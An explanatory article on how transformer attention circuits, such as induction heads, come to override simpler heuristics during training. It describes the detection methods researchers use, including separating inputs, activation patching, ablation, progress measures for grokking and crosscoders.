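# How new attention circuits take over from earlier heuristics during transformer training, and how the change is detected

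## Attention circuits, heuristics and what counts as a takeover

A transformer is a type of neural network that reads a sequence of symbols and predicts the next one or a missing one. Nearly all current language models are transformers. Training adjusts a transformer's weights, the numbers that determine its predictions, in many small steps, but the predictions often improve unevenly. A model may first learn a simple rule that gives the right answer on part of the data, then improve little for a while, then develop an internal mechanism that computes the answer properly. Researchers have followed such changes in toy models that predict random symbol sequences, in models that trace variables through short programs, and in language models trained on ordinary text. Their findings differ on what happens to the simple rule and on whether it helps or delays the later mechanism.

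### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

The symbols are *tokens*, which can be words, pieces of words, digits or punctuation marks. The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector at each position the *residual stream* and treats it as a communication channel. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its result to it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

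The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in the largest, so different components can write to different parts of it without interfering with each other. What one layer writes stays there unless a later layer cancels it. So if an early layer writes an old rule's crude guess into the stream, later layers can still read that guess, even when the final answer comes from somewhere else.

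A standard layer has a set of *attention heads*, which work in parallel and move information between positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. Some of the toy models leave out the MLPs to make the heads easier to study.

### What one attention head does

At each position, an attention head selects which positions to copy information from. In most language models, a head can read only from the current position and earlier ones. In BERT, a model that fills in missing words, it can read from any position.

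Three vectors do the work. Write xᵢ for the residual stream at position i, and Q, K, V and O for four matrices that the head learns in training. The head computes a *query* qᵢ = Qxᵢ at the position that receives information, and a *key* kⱼ = Kxⱼ and a *value* vⱼ = Vxⱼ at every position that could supply it. The match between query and key gives a score (leaving out a scaling constant), and an operation called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

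sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ  aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ)

The head then adds O Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ to the stream at position i. Queries and keys therefore determine which positions the head attends to, and values determine what it copies from them. Elhage and colleagues stress that the two are separable, so a head can change what it copies while still choosing positions the same way, or the reverse.

Because heads read from the stream, a head in a later layer can depend on what a head in an earlier layer wrote. This is called *composition*. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three forms by which part of the later head receives the earlier output: its queries (Q-composition), its keys (K-composition) or its values (V-composition). Q- and K-composition change where the later head attends, while V-composition changes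 only what it moves, so the pair acts like a single head that makes two hops.

A *circuit* is a set of connected components that together carry out one identifiable computation. *Beyond Induction Heads* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a subgraph of the network with a distinct function. The standard example uses two attention heads.

### The induction circuit, step by step

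In the sequence D A B C A, the last token, A, also appeared earlier, where B followed it. If the pattern repeats, the next token should be B.

A single head that works directly on the tokens has trouble with this. It can easily find the earlier A, because the two tokens match, but it would then copy A. To copy B, it has to attend to the next position, and nothing in the token B indicates that an A came before it, so an earlier layer has to supply that information.

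*The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2024) gives an explicit construction with two layers and one head per layer. The construction divides the residual stream into three slots for the position's own token, the preceding token and the output.

In the first layer, the *previous-token head* at every position attends to the position just before it and copies that token into the second slot. In the second layer, the head at the final position forms its query from the first slot, which holds A. It forms its keys from the second slot, which holds the token before each position. A key adds c to the score only if it matches the query.

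| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own token | D | A | B | C | A |
| Preceding token, written by layer 1 | none | D | A | B | C |
| Score in layer 2 for the query A | 0 | 0 | c | 0 | 0 |

Only position 3 matches, so the second head copies the token there, B, to the output at position 5, and the model predicts B. This second head is the *induction head*. Its keys use the output of the first head, the previous-token head, and this dependence is called K-composition.

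The larger c is, the more weight the head gives position 3. With c = 0, all five positions get 20%. With c = 1, the matching position gets about 40%, and with c = 5, about 97%. If A had occurred several times before, the weight would be divided evenly among the tokens that followed it. For example, if B had followed A twice and C once, a head with a large c would give B two thirds of the weight and C one third.

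The circuit's rule applies whatever A and B are, so it works even on repeated strings of random tokens, as Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) point out in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. It needs no stored table of which token follows which. In trained models, unlike in the construction, the slots are directions in the stream rather than separate compartments. Some architectures also allow a different route, in which the model manipulates positional information. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) traced the two steps in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, on a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt". The heads that retrieved "Sally" responded both to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular.

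### Heuristics

In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) define *heuristics* as simplified decision rules that approximate a solution without fully solving the task. In their task, the model reads a program made of assignments and has to give the value of one variable. A small example is the program `b = 8`, `k = 3`, `q = b`, where the model has to give the value of `q`. The proper method goes from `q` to `b` and from `b` to 8. A model that always answers with the first number in the program also gets 8. If the model is asked for `k` instead, this rule still gives 8, but the right answer is 3. The rule's accuracy depends on how often the first number in the program is the answer.

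The second example is predicting the most frequent token. Edelman and colleagues use sequences in which each token depends on the one before it, and a model can do moderately well on these by counting tokens and ignoring their order. In the sequence B B A C B B A C B B A, a counting rule predicts B because it makes up 6 of the 11 tokens. The induction circuit predicts C because C followed both earlier As.

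The counting heuristic also uses attention. A head that spreads its attention evenly over all positions and copies their tokens produces exactly the token frequencies. In the two-layer construction, the second head does this when c = 0. If the previous-token head works, raising c turns the counting rule into the induction circuit, using the same copying mechanism throughout. The heuristic and the circuit can therefore be close together in the weights, though whether training follows this path is an empirical question.

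### Learning from the input and learning in the weights

*Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two ways a model can get an answer, and several of the cases depend on this distinction. The paper's models see pictures of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then have to label a final picture. If the sequence already contains another example of that character, the model can look it up and copy its label. This is *in-context learning*, in which the model solves the task using information in the input, without any change to its weights. If the character keeps the same label throughout training, the model can instead store the association in its weights and use it to answer, which is *in-weights learning*.

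The term in-context learning also has a broader meaning, not tied to a particular task. Olsson and colleagues measure it by how much better a model predicts tokens late in a text than tokens early in it. A model could score well on that measure and still fail the picture task, so it helps to know which meaning a result relies on.

Neither kind of learning corresponds to just heuristics or just proper solutions. The rule that counts tokens and the rule that picks the first number are both in-context, since they use only information from the input, but both are crude heuristics.

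### Takeover, and what happens to the old mechanism

To track these changes, researchers save *checkpoints*, copies of the model's weights at particular moments of training, and examine them afterwards. The spacing of the checkpoints limits how precisely researchers can date a change. Between changes there is often a *plateau*, a stretch in which accuracy and the loss (the measure of prediction error that training reduces) barely move, although the weights keep changing.

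A *takeover* is the point in training when a new circuit, rather than the earlier heuristic, starts to determine the output on inputs where the two disagree. The definition is limited to these inputs because when the two agree, the output alone doesn't show which one determined it. For example, the heuristic and the variable-tracing circuit agree when the program's answer is its first number. The new circuit may also exist well before the takeover but be too weak to determine the output. Because two strategies can coexist in one model, Singh and colleagues call the one that determines its answers *dominant*. If dominance shifts gradually, the date of the takeover depends on a convention. The most natural one is the moment when the new circuit determines the output on half of the inputs where the two disagree.

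Three things can then happen to the old mechanism, possibly in combination. In *replacement*, it stops operating, so in the program task no component would carry the first number to the answer position simply because it came first. In *override*, that component still delivers the first number, but the new circuit has more influence on the output whenever the two would give different answers. In *reuse*, parts of the old mechanism become part of the new circuit. For example, a head that used to fetch the first number might now fetch whichever number the variable-tracing heads point to.

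The literature doesn't always distinguish between replacement, override and reuse. Wu and colleagues write that their model's final solution "builds upon, rather than replaces" its earlier heuristics, which on its own could describe override or reuse equally well. The difference matters when the old components are removed. After a replacement, removing them does not harm the new circuit. After an override, it might even help, if the old guess still causes occasional errors. But if the new circuit reuses the old components, removing them would damage it.

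### Why a jump in accuracy is not enough

Suppose a test contains 1,000 programs and the first-number rule gets 600 of them right. A new circuit then forms that can solve all 1,000, and accuracy climbs from 60% to 100%. The accuracy curve is the same whether the change is a replacement, an override or reuse. After a replacement, the new circuit handles every program. After an override, the first-number rule may still supply the answer on the 600, while the new circuit overrides it on the other 400. After reuse, the same set of heads performs a different function.

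Accuracy can jump without a takeover. A model that has learned to read off the first number could add a second rule, such as reading off the number on line 2 under certain conditions, and gain many points without tracing any variables.

A model can also change how it does a task while its accuracy curve stays flat. In Chan and colleagues' task, when the final character also appears earlier in the sequence with its usual label, the model can get the same answer by finding the label in the sequence or recalling it from training. It could switch from one method to the other without any change in its accuracy on such sequences. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) uses the phrase "behavior-mechanism decoupling" for a related situation, in which the attention heads that handle a grammatical task can change after performance on it has settled.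 Dating a takeover therefore requires inputs on which the old heuristic and the new circuit give different answers. The output on those inputs is the same whether the heuristic has been overridden or has stopped operating, so researchers have to intervene inside the model to tell which has happened.

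## How a change of circuit is detected

Some detection methods use only a model's outputs, some use its attention weights, and others alter the model and measure the effect. Altering the model generally gives better evidence about which mechanism produces an answer, but it takes more work and can mislead in its own ways. Most of the studies therefore combine several methods.

### Inputs on which the two mechanisms disagree

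The simplest test uses *separating inputs*, on which the heuristic and the new circuit give different answers. The researcher records which answer the model gives at each checkpoint. An ordinary test set may contain few such inputs, and then its average score can hide the change completely. Take 1,000 test inputs, of which 50 are separating inputs and 950 have an answer that the heuristic also gets right:

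| | Checkpoint A | Checkpoint B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct among the 950 shared inputs | 950 | 910 |
| Correct among the 50 separating inputs | 0 | 40 |
| Average accuracy | 95% | 95% |
| Accuracy on separating inputs | 0% | 80% |

At checkpoint A, the heuristic determines every answer. By checkpoint B, a new circuit has taken over but is still unreliable. It solves most of the separating inputs but gets 40 easy inputs wrong, so the average accuracy doesn't change.

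Counting the heuristic's answers, the circuit's answers and all other answers separately helps to distinguish a takeover from guessing. If the heuristic's share falls from 100% to 50% because the model has started guessing, the circuit has not taken over. Singh and colleagues use a flip test, which swaps the labels of the two examples in the input so that two strategies predict different labels. They count only these two labels as possible answers, which fixes chance at 50% but removes the third outcome. A score of 50% could then mean that the strategies are evenly balanced or that the model is guessing. Their other tests, on which only certain strategies can beat chance, help to show which is happening.

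Separating inputs distinguish only between rules the researcher has thought of, so an unforeseen second heuristic can be mistaken for the new circuit. The inputs may also be unlike anything in the training data, as flipped labels are, and a model may treat unfamiliar inputs differently. As the previous section explained, separating inputs also can't show whether the old heuristic still operates.

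### Dating the change on a curve

Once there is a score for each checkpoint, a rule can pick out the moment of change, so that nobody has to judge it by eye. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, a study of how BERT learns grammar, look for the sharpest upward bend in a score f, where t is the training step and Δ a chosen distance:

break(f, Δ) = the t that maximises [f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

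Suppose accuracy at steps 0, 1,000, 2,000, 3,000, 4,000 and 5,000 is 10, 10, 12, 40, 60 and 62%. With Δ = 1,000, the expression equals 2 at step 1,000, 26 at step 2,000, −8 at step 3,000 and −18 at step 4,000. The break is therefore at step 2,000, the last checkpoint before the steep climb. If there is no checkpoint Δ steps away, Chen and colleagues estimate the missing value from the available ones. For a quantity that falls, such as the loss, the formula gives the point where the fall levels off. Reversing the sign gives the point where the fall starts.

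Minegishi and colleagues use a threshold on the rise itself:

ΔAccuracy(t) = Accuracy(t + 100) − Accuracy(t)

One rule places a phase boundary wherever the metric rises by more than 2.5 percentage points in 100 steps. This rule can find several changes in one run, but it can miss a slow one. A steady gain of 25 points over 2,000 steps, for example, is only 1.25 points per 100 steps. The formula break(f, Δ) instead returns a single point, where the curve bends upward most. Every curve has such a point, even if it is smooth or contains only noise, so the formula returns a result whether or not a change occurred. Repeating the training run with other random seeds and trying other values of Δ shows whether the point is stable.

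Some jumps come from the way a score is defined. Suppose an answer has five tokens and counts as correct only if all five are right. If the model gets each token right with probability 0.6, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right 8% of the time. At 0.8 the figure is 33%, and at 0.95 it is 77%. Steady progress on single tokens therefore looks like a sudden gain on whole answers. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many abrupt improvements in language models arise from such thresholded scores. Chen and colleagues repeated their analysis with continuous scores, and separately plotted their results against the size of the weights instead of the training step. The abrupt changes remained, so the threshold had not caused them.

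The available checkpoints also limit how precisely a circuit's formation can be dated. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, dates the induction circuit in the language model OLMoE to 20 billion tokens of training, but that is the earliest published checkpoint, so the circuit could have formed at any time before it.

Neither rule says anything about mechanism, and accuracy can jump without a takeover.

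### Following attention patterns

If researchers have an idea of which positions the new circuit reads from, they can measure how much attention each head gives those positions and follow the figure across checkpoints. Minegishi and colleagues use inputs with four pairs of an item and its label, followed by a ninth token, the item that the model has to label. Write a(i, j) for the weight that position i gives to position j. Their three scores are then:

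| Score | Formula | What a high value means |
|---|---|---|
| Bigram | a(9, 9) | The last position reads from itself |
| Label attention | a(9, 2) + a(9, 4) + a(9, 6) + a(9, 8) | The last position reads from the labels |
| Chunk example | [a(2, 1) + a(4, 3) + a(6, 5) + a(8, 7)] / 4 | Each label reads from the item before it |

Such scores can reveal a change that does not show in accuracy. In a version of the model with two heads per layer, accuracy rose smoothly, but the bigram score of one second-layer head rose sharply around step 30,000.

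Checking every head for a known pattern is more practical in a large model. Xu divides the attention a head gives to the expected position by the average attention it gives to other positions, and counts the head as part of the induction circuit if the ratio exceeds 50. In sequences of 256 tokens, the threshold is somewhat under a fifth of the head's total attention.

The main error in detecting a change of circuit is to assume that a head's attention shows how much the model uses the head. Attention shows where a head reads, but it doesn't determine what the head writes, and later layers may ignore the result. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) follows one head in a language model with 160 million parameters and records both its attention to a repeated word and a projection that measures what the head writes. Between steps 3,000 and 5,000, the attention fell from 0.849 to 0.692, while the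 projection went from −1.338 to −4.590. The attention alone would suggest that the head was losing importance, although what it wrote had more than tripled in strength.

One remedy is to set the attention by hand. Singh and colleagues forced individual second-layer heads to give a chosen weight to the correct label and the remaining weight to the incorrect one, then ran the rest of the network on the result. The predictions followed the chosen weight almost perfectly, which shows that these heads copy the labels they attend to.

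### Patching and ablation at every checkpoint

*Activation patching* runs a model on two inputs that differ in one controlled way and replaces an internal value from one run with the corresponding value from the other. If the output changes to match the other run's, the replaced value carried information the model uses. Wu and colleagues change the number at the start of a chain of variables, for example from 8 to 5, and check whether patching one location makes the model answer 5. Repeating this at many checkpoints shows when each location begins to affect the answer.

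They report two scores. One uses the *logit*, the raw number that the model assigns to each possible answer before softmax turns the numbers into probabilities. The *normalised logit difference* is

(logit of the new number with the patch − its logit without the patch) / largest such difference at any location

Suppose the logit of 5 is −1 without a patch, 5 with a patch at one location, and 7 with a patch at the most effective location. The normalised difference at the first location is 6/8, or 0.75. This score is useful for comparing locations at a single checkpoint, but not for comparing the strength of effects across training, because the most effective location always scores 1, whether its patch moves the logit by 0.2 or by 8.

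To compare checkpoints, Wu and colleagues use the *patching success rate*, the share of programs on which the patched model ranks the new number first. This measure also has the threshold problem, because a signal can grow for a long time before the new number outranks every other answer.

A high success rate shows that the patched location can change the answer. A low rate is harder to interpret. If a heuristic and a circuit both deliver the number 8 to the output by separate routes, patching one may change nothing, because the other still delivers 8. A researcher could then wrongly conclude that the patched route is inactive.

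*Ablation* removes a component's contribution. Xu sets the output of whole groups of heads to zero and compares the damage with that from removing random heads in the same layers. Later layers may never receive a zero output in normal operation, so some researchers substitute the component's average output instead. Yao and colleagues measure both necessity (whether removing a head impairs the behaviour) and sufficiency (whether that head is enough to produce it), and score each head by the smaller of the two.

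Ablation and attention scores can give different dates and point to different heads. *Training Trajectories Determine Circuit Removability in Annealable Soft-Prior Transformers* (2026) compares them on an induction task, in small models whose built-in prior fades out by about step 1,050. In all three runs, the head with the most attention-weighted value on the correct token was in the second layer, and this measure crossed its threshold at step 1,500. The head whose removal did the most damage was in the first layer, and the ablation measure crossed its threshold at step 1,200. Measurements were 300 steps apart, so the difference is a single interval, but it was the same in every run. A likely reason is that induction needs a first-layer head to prepare the information, and a score for attention to the answer doesn't measure that step. Xu found a similar gap in larger models, where some early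 induction heads later stopped passing the attention test, yet removing them still impaired induction.

A large drop in performance after ablation doesn't prove that the task requires the component. Chen and colleagues point out that a component can look essential at test time only because other parts of the network have become entangled with it. The small two-layer model that Singh and colleagues studied is an example. Late in training, removing the entire first layer caused a large loss of accuracy, but cutting only that layer's direct route to the output reduced accuracy from 98.7% to 98.5%.

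Removing only the first layer's contribution to the second layer's values reduced accuracy to 59.3%, and removing only its contribution to the keys reduced accuracy to 57.5%, where chance is 50%. Removing only its contribution to the queries left accuracy at 95.4%. The trained network therefore depends heavily on the first layer for the second layer's keys and values. But a model with just one layer can learn the same strategy, so the task itself doesn't require this dependence.

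### Moving layers between checkpoints

Transplants test which part of a network caused a change during training. A two-layer model at step t can be written as (Aₜ, Bₜ), where A is the first layer and B is the second. If the model's behaviour changes between steps 1,000 and 5,000, either layer could be the cause. A researcher can combine the old first layer with the new second layer, giving (A₁₀₀₀, B₅₀₀₀), and test the opposite pair, (A₅₀₀₀, B₁₀₀₀). If the behaviour depends almost entirely on which first layer is used, the change is in the first layer.

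Singh and colleagues fixed one half of the network to its weights from a single checkpoint and let the other half change as it normally did over the whole training run. This allowed them to trace a change of strategy to the first layer. Patching at one checkpoint can't establish this, because it shows which components matter at that moment, and a component may matter throughout training without being what changed.

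A successful transplant is more informative than a failed one. If a hybrid of two checkpoints behaves like one of them, the transplanted layer must be compatible with the layers around it. A breakdown is ambiguous, because the transplanted layer might really have changed, or the layers from the two checkpoints might no longer use the same directions in the residual stream. Transplants between separate training runs would usually fail for this second reason, since a head that does a given job in one run may be in a different place in another. The method also identifies only the layer that changed, not which of its heads did.

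### Intervening during training

All the methods so far examine a finished run or its checkpoints. To find out whether a later ability needed a mechanism to develop, researchers have to change the training itself and compare the result with an ordinary run. Chen and colleagues did this in BERT by adding a term to the loss that penalises or rewards attention between grammatically related words. They did so because the strength of this attention pattern didn't correlate with the model's abilities across random seeds, so observation alone gave little evidence that the pattern mattered.

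Researchers can also allow only one mechanism to form. Minegishi and colleagues masked a model's attention during training so that only the pattern of an intermediate phase remained, and the model reached almost exactly the accuracy they had calculated for that pattern. This is good evidence that the pattern is enough to explain the phase.

Experiments that penalize an attention pattern during training give the strongest evidence about cause and effect in a model's development, but the penalty rarely affects only its target. The pattern may serve several purposes, and the model has to adapt to the altered loss in any case. A natural control would be a penalty of equal strength on an unrelated pattern. If an ability never appears in the altered run, it might still have appeared with longer training.

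### Progress measures and the modular-addition network

A *progress measure* is a score that tracks how far a mechanism has formed, ideally well before the outputs change. The best-known example is from *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023). They trained a one-layer transformer with four attention heads to add numbers modulo 113, where sums wrap around to 0 at 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. The model trained on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs.

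The network soon got every training pair right, but its accuracy on the unseen test pairs stayed low. After about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data), test accuracy rose to nearly 100%. This delayed jump is called *grokking*.

Nanda and colleagues worked out how the finished network adds. It places each number on a circle, at an angle proportional to the number, so that addition becomes rotation. For a frequency k, let w = 2πk/113. The network represents each input a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), does the same for b, and combines them with the standard identities:

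cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)
sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The network then gives each possible answer c a score proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the right answer. A single frequency would separate the answers poorly, because the nearest wrong answer on the circle scores 0.998 and the right one scores 1. The network uses five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). The nearest wrong answer is different for each frequency, so only the right answer gets the top score at all five. Removing everything except these frequencies from the output reduced the loss by 70%, while removing any one of the five raised it considerably.

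Because the addition circuit uses five known frequencies, researchers could measure it separately from memorisation at every point in training. *Restricted loss* is the loss when only those five frequencies remain in the output, so it shows how well the circuit works alone. *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training pairs after removing those frequencies, so it shows how well the model would do without the circuit. Memorised answers are spread across many frequencies, so removing five hardly affects them.

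| Phase | Epochs | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | still high | begins to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | drops suddenly | continues to fall | levels off |

In the middle phase, the circuit grows for thousands of epochs before test accuracy jumps. The model answers the training pairs correctly throughout, but the rise in excluded loss means that its answers depend more and more on the circuit. The circuit has no visible effect on the test pairs yet, probably because the memorising components still interfere with it. Test accuracy jumps during cleanup, when training removes those components.

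By the definition used here, the takeover on unseen pairs therefore happens long after the circuit has started to form. The circuit replaces a memorised table rather than a heuristic that works on part of the data. The networks grokked only when trained with *weight decay*, which shrinks the weights during training, or some other form of regularisation.

Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis took a lot of manual work, that the two losses apply only to this kind of task, and that neither can predict when the jump will come. Computing the losses required knowing the five frequencies of the finished network, so they couldn't have given advance warning. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), researchers usually analyse the completed mechanism, derive a measure from it and then apply the measure to earlier checkpoints.

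### What backward tracing misses

Working backwards from the final circuit is a reasonable way to find out when that circuit formed, but it reveals little about components that did the job earlier and have since taken on other roles. Several of the methods above have this limitation. Wu and colleagues, for instance, chose which locations to patch in earlier checkpoints based on an analysis that began with the final checkpoint.

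*Copying Before Suppression* selects a head in the mature 160-million-parameter model and traces it back through training. The head gave 0.009 of its attention to the repeated word at step 2,000, where the model's performance was at its lowest, and 0.849 at step 3,000, as performance recovered. The researchers conclude that the head became strongly engaged around the recovery, but they don't claim that it developed steadily. For a larger model they had only two checkpoints, so they claim only that the head differs between those two.

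The alternative is to test every head again at every checkpoint. Xu did this in three language models and found that early checkpoints already contained two thirds of the final induction heads, but that the early and final sets of heads overlapped by only about a third. The overlap is smaller because it is measured against all the heads in either set. For example, if there are 16 early heads and 9 final ones, with 6 in both sets, then 6 of the 9 final heads were present early, but the overlap is 6 out of 19 distinct heads, or 32%. Tracing only the final heads backward would find the 6 and miss the 10 that dropped out.

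However, selecting heads anew at each checkpoint can exaggerate change. *Time Course MechInterp* (2025) compares the active heads at different checkpoints of the language model OLMo-7B. For the heads most specific to particular answers, the overlap between the final model and the checkpoint just before it was only 0.2. The paper interprets this as heads frequently changing roles, but small fluctuations could also move heads near the selection threshold on or off the list. Selecting heads twice at the same checkpoint, with different test inputs, would show how much of the turnover is noise.

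### Measuring the complexity of each head

Some methods don't require a guess about the circuit in advance. One of them measures how precisely training has fixed the weights of each head. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, build on the *local learning coefficient*, a measure of complexity from a mathematical theory of learning. It describes how quickly the set of almost equally good weights shrinks as the tolerance for extra loss gets smaller. If V(ε) is the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the current loss, the coefficient is

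λ = −log₂ [V(ε/2) / V(ε)] as ε approaches 0

Suppose a model has two weights, x and y, and its loss is x² + y². The settings with loss at most ε form a disc with area πε. Halving ε halves the area, so λ = 1. If the loss is x² instead, y makes no difference, so the settings form a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, and λ = ½. The coefficient is therefore higher when more weights must have precise values to keep the loss low.

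Real models have too many weights to calculate the volume directly, so it is estimated from random samples of nearby weights, drawn to favour low loss. The estimate is based on how far the samples' average loss exceeds the current loss. The *refined* version varies only the weights of one component, such as a single head, and can also use a chosen type of data, such as computer code.

Wang and colleagues applied this to a two-layer language model without MLPs. The heads' curves looked alike at first and then diverged. An algorithm sorted the heads by the shape of their curves alone, and the resulting groups matched types that the researchers had identified separately, including previous-token heads, induction heads and heads that memorise common short sequences. In the second layer, heads with low coefficients tended to follow simple algorithms such as induction, while those with higher coefficients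 had memorised more sequences.

At the end of training, the two induction heads had nearly the same coefficient on general text but very different coefficients on code. Ablation confirmed that the head with the higher coefficient on code was more involved in patterns of punctuation and special characters.

The method also gave evidence that heads change roles during training. Wang and colleagues measured how much information each head held about patterns that a one-layer model can predict. Relative to the head's total information, this amount began to decline around the time previous-token heads formed. At step 8,500, some heads that later became induction or previous-token heads were still helping to predict simple sequences. Training seems to reuse the heads themselves, although the coefficient alone can't show whether any of their earlier computation survives in the new role.

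The theory assumes that the weights are at a local minimum of the loss, which is unlikely mid-training. The true coefficient of a transformer is also unknown, so nobody can check the estimates directly. Wang and colleagues trust the ranking of heads more than the estimated values. A divergence between two curves doesn't show what either head computes, so researchers still need the attention scores and ablations described above.

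### Dictionaries shared between checkpoints

Another approach tracks the features that a model represents. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small, separate network that rewrites a model's internal vectors as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each direction, or *feature*, may correspond to something recognisable, such as plural nouns. Researchers could train one dictionary per checkpoint, but they would then have to match the features at step 10,000 to those at step 1,000. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) notes that this matching is error-prone, because dictionaries trained from different random seeds learn partly different features.

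A *crosscoder* avoids the matching by learning one dictionary for all the checkpoints together. For an input x at checkpoint t,

vector(x, t) ≈ Σ_f z_f(x) d_f(t)

Here z_f(x) is the strength of feature f on that input and is the same at every checkpoint, while the direction d_f(t) can differ between checkpoints. If the length of d_f(t) is close to zero early in training and large later, the feature has emerged in between. If the length shrinks again, the feature has faded. Researchers also commonly use the technique to compare a base model with a fine-tuned version. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) uses a ratio that is near 1 for features specific to the base model and near 0.5 for features shared by both models.

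*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) trains crosscoders on pairs and triplets of checkpoints from language model pretraining and estimates how much each feature influences the output at each checkpoint. One feature responds to the word fragment "-ans", as in "vans". Its share of influence was 0.53 after 1 billion tokens, 0.33 after 4 billion and 0.15 after 286 billion. A researcher who started from the final model might have overlooked this feature, since most of its influence came early.

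The crosscoder doesn't reconstruct the model's vectors exactly. Replacing those vectors with its output usually raised the loss by less than 0.2. When the checkpoints were far apart in training, the loss rose by about 0.35 and more dictionary entries never became active. So the method works worst across long stretches of training, where a feature is most likely to have disappeared.

*Learning to Read Out* instead applies a crosscoder to the weight matrix that converts the final vector into a score for each token. This gives each feature a curve showing the length of its direction at each checkpoint. The paper explains that multiplying all of a feature's lengths by the same factor doesn't alter the fit, so only the shape of the curve is meaningful. The curves can show that a feature's direction tripled in length between two checkpoints, but not that one feature is stronger than another.

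Crosscoders show what a model represents but not which attention heads compute it. If the old heuristic and the new circuit both write the same value along the same direction in the residual stream, a crosscoder may show a single feature throughout the takeover. Researchers then need to patch the heads to tell the two mechanisms apart.

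## Markov chains: from counting tokens to counting pairs

The simplest case uses random sequences made from two or three distinct symbols. Edelman and colleagues chose this task because they could write both the heuristic and the best rule as formulas and compare a model's predictions with each throughout training.

### The task and its two rules

A *Markov chain* moves between states at random, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. A table called the transition matrix lists these probabilities, with one row for each state. If the first row of a three-state chain's matrix is 10%, 60% and 30%, then state 1 leads to state 2 in 60% of cases.

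Edelman and colleagues drew a new transition matrix for every training sequence, generated 100 states from it, and trained the model to predict each next state. Because each matrix was used for only one sequence, the model couldn't store the probabilities in its weights and had to estimate them from the sequence. The model had two layers with one attention head each, no MLPs, and a residual stream of 16 dimensions. Each training run took less than ten minutes on a single graphics card.

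Suppose the sequence so far is 1 2 1 2 1 3 1 2 1. The *unigram* rule is the token-counting heuristic described earlier. State 1 makes up five of the nine tokens, state 2 three and state 3 one. The *bigram* rule counts pairs. It considers only what followed earlier occurrences of the current state, which is 1. There are N = 4 of these, followed by 2 three times and by 3 once. The rule is then

P(next state is j) = (number of times j followed 1, plus 1) / (N + 3)

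The added 1 and 3 come from how the matrices were drawn, with every possible row equally likely. They make the estimate one third for each state before any observations, and they prevent a single observation from producing certainty. With k states, the denominator is N + k.

| Probability of the next state | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform guess | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Unigram rule | 5/9 | 3/9 | 1/9 |
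| Bigram rule | 1/7 | 4/7 | 2/7 |

The unigram rule favours state 1 and the bigram rule favours state 2, so this sequence is a separating input. The bigram rule is very nearly optimal for this task.

### Three stages of training

The loss fell quickly at first, barely changed for a long time, and then fell quickly again. To find out what the model was doing in each stage, Edelman and colleagues measured the distance between its output and each rule's output with the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. If a rule gives state j the probability pⱼ and the model gives it qⱼ, the divergence is

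D = Σⱼ pⱼ ln(pⱼ / qⱼ)

The divergence is zero when the model's prediction matches the rule's exactly. For example, if the model gives the three states 50%, 35% and 15% after the sequence above, its divergence is 0.009 from the unigram rule, 0.115 from the uniform guess and 0.285 from the bigram rule, so it is counting tokens on this input.

Averaged over many sequences, the model's output began at the uniform guess, then moved close to the unigram rule and stayed there throughout the plateau. At the second drop in the loss, the divergence from the bigram rule fell while the divergence from the unigram rule rose, which shows when the takeover happened. Ten runs with different random seeds went through the same stages, although the length of the plateau varied. Adding MLPs didn't change the order of the stages.

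The attention weights changed at the same time. After about 3,000 training sequences, both heads spread their attention almost evenly. By about 121,000, their attention matched the induction circuit's. Edelman and colleagues call the circuit a *statistical induction head* because it reproduces the frequencies of all the earlier continuations instead of copying one of them. A one-layer model never improved on the unigram rule, even with eight times as much training.

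Each layer has only one head, so the second-layer head that spread its attention evenly during the plateau is also the one that later picks out the matching positions. This looks like reuse, but the evidence is incomplete because Edelman and colleagues inspected the heads without ablating them, and the first-layer head could also have supplied some of the token counts directly to the output. They also point out that a change in the first layer could greatly alter the second layer's attention map while the second layer's own weights barely changed.

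### Why the first layer waits for the second

To explain the plateau, Edelman and colleagues reduced the transformer to two sets of weights. In the first layer, a weight a_d determines how much each position reads from the position d steps back, and these weights add up to 1. In the second layer, a table W gives a score to each combination of the current state x_T and a state that the first layer has found. The total score of position i is

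score(i) = Σ_d a_d W(x_T, xᵢ₋_d)

The model adds this score to its output for the state at position i.

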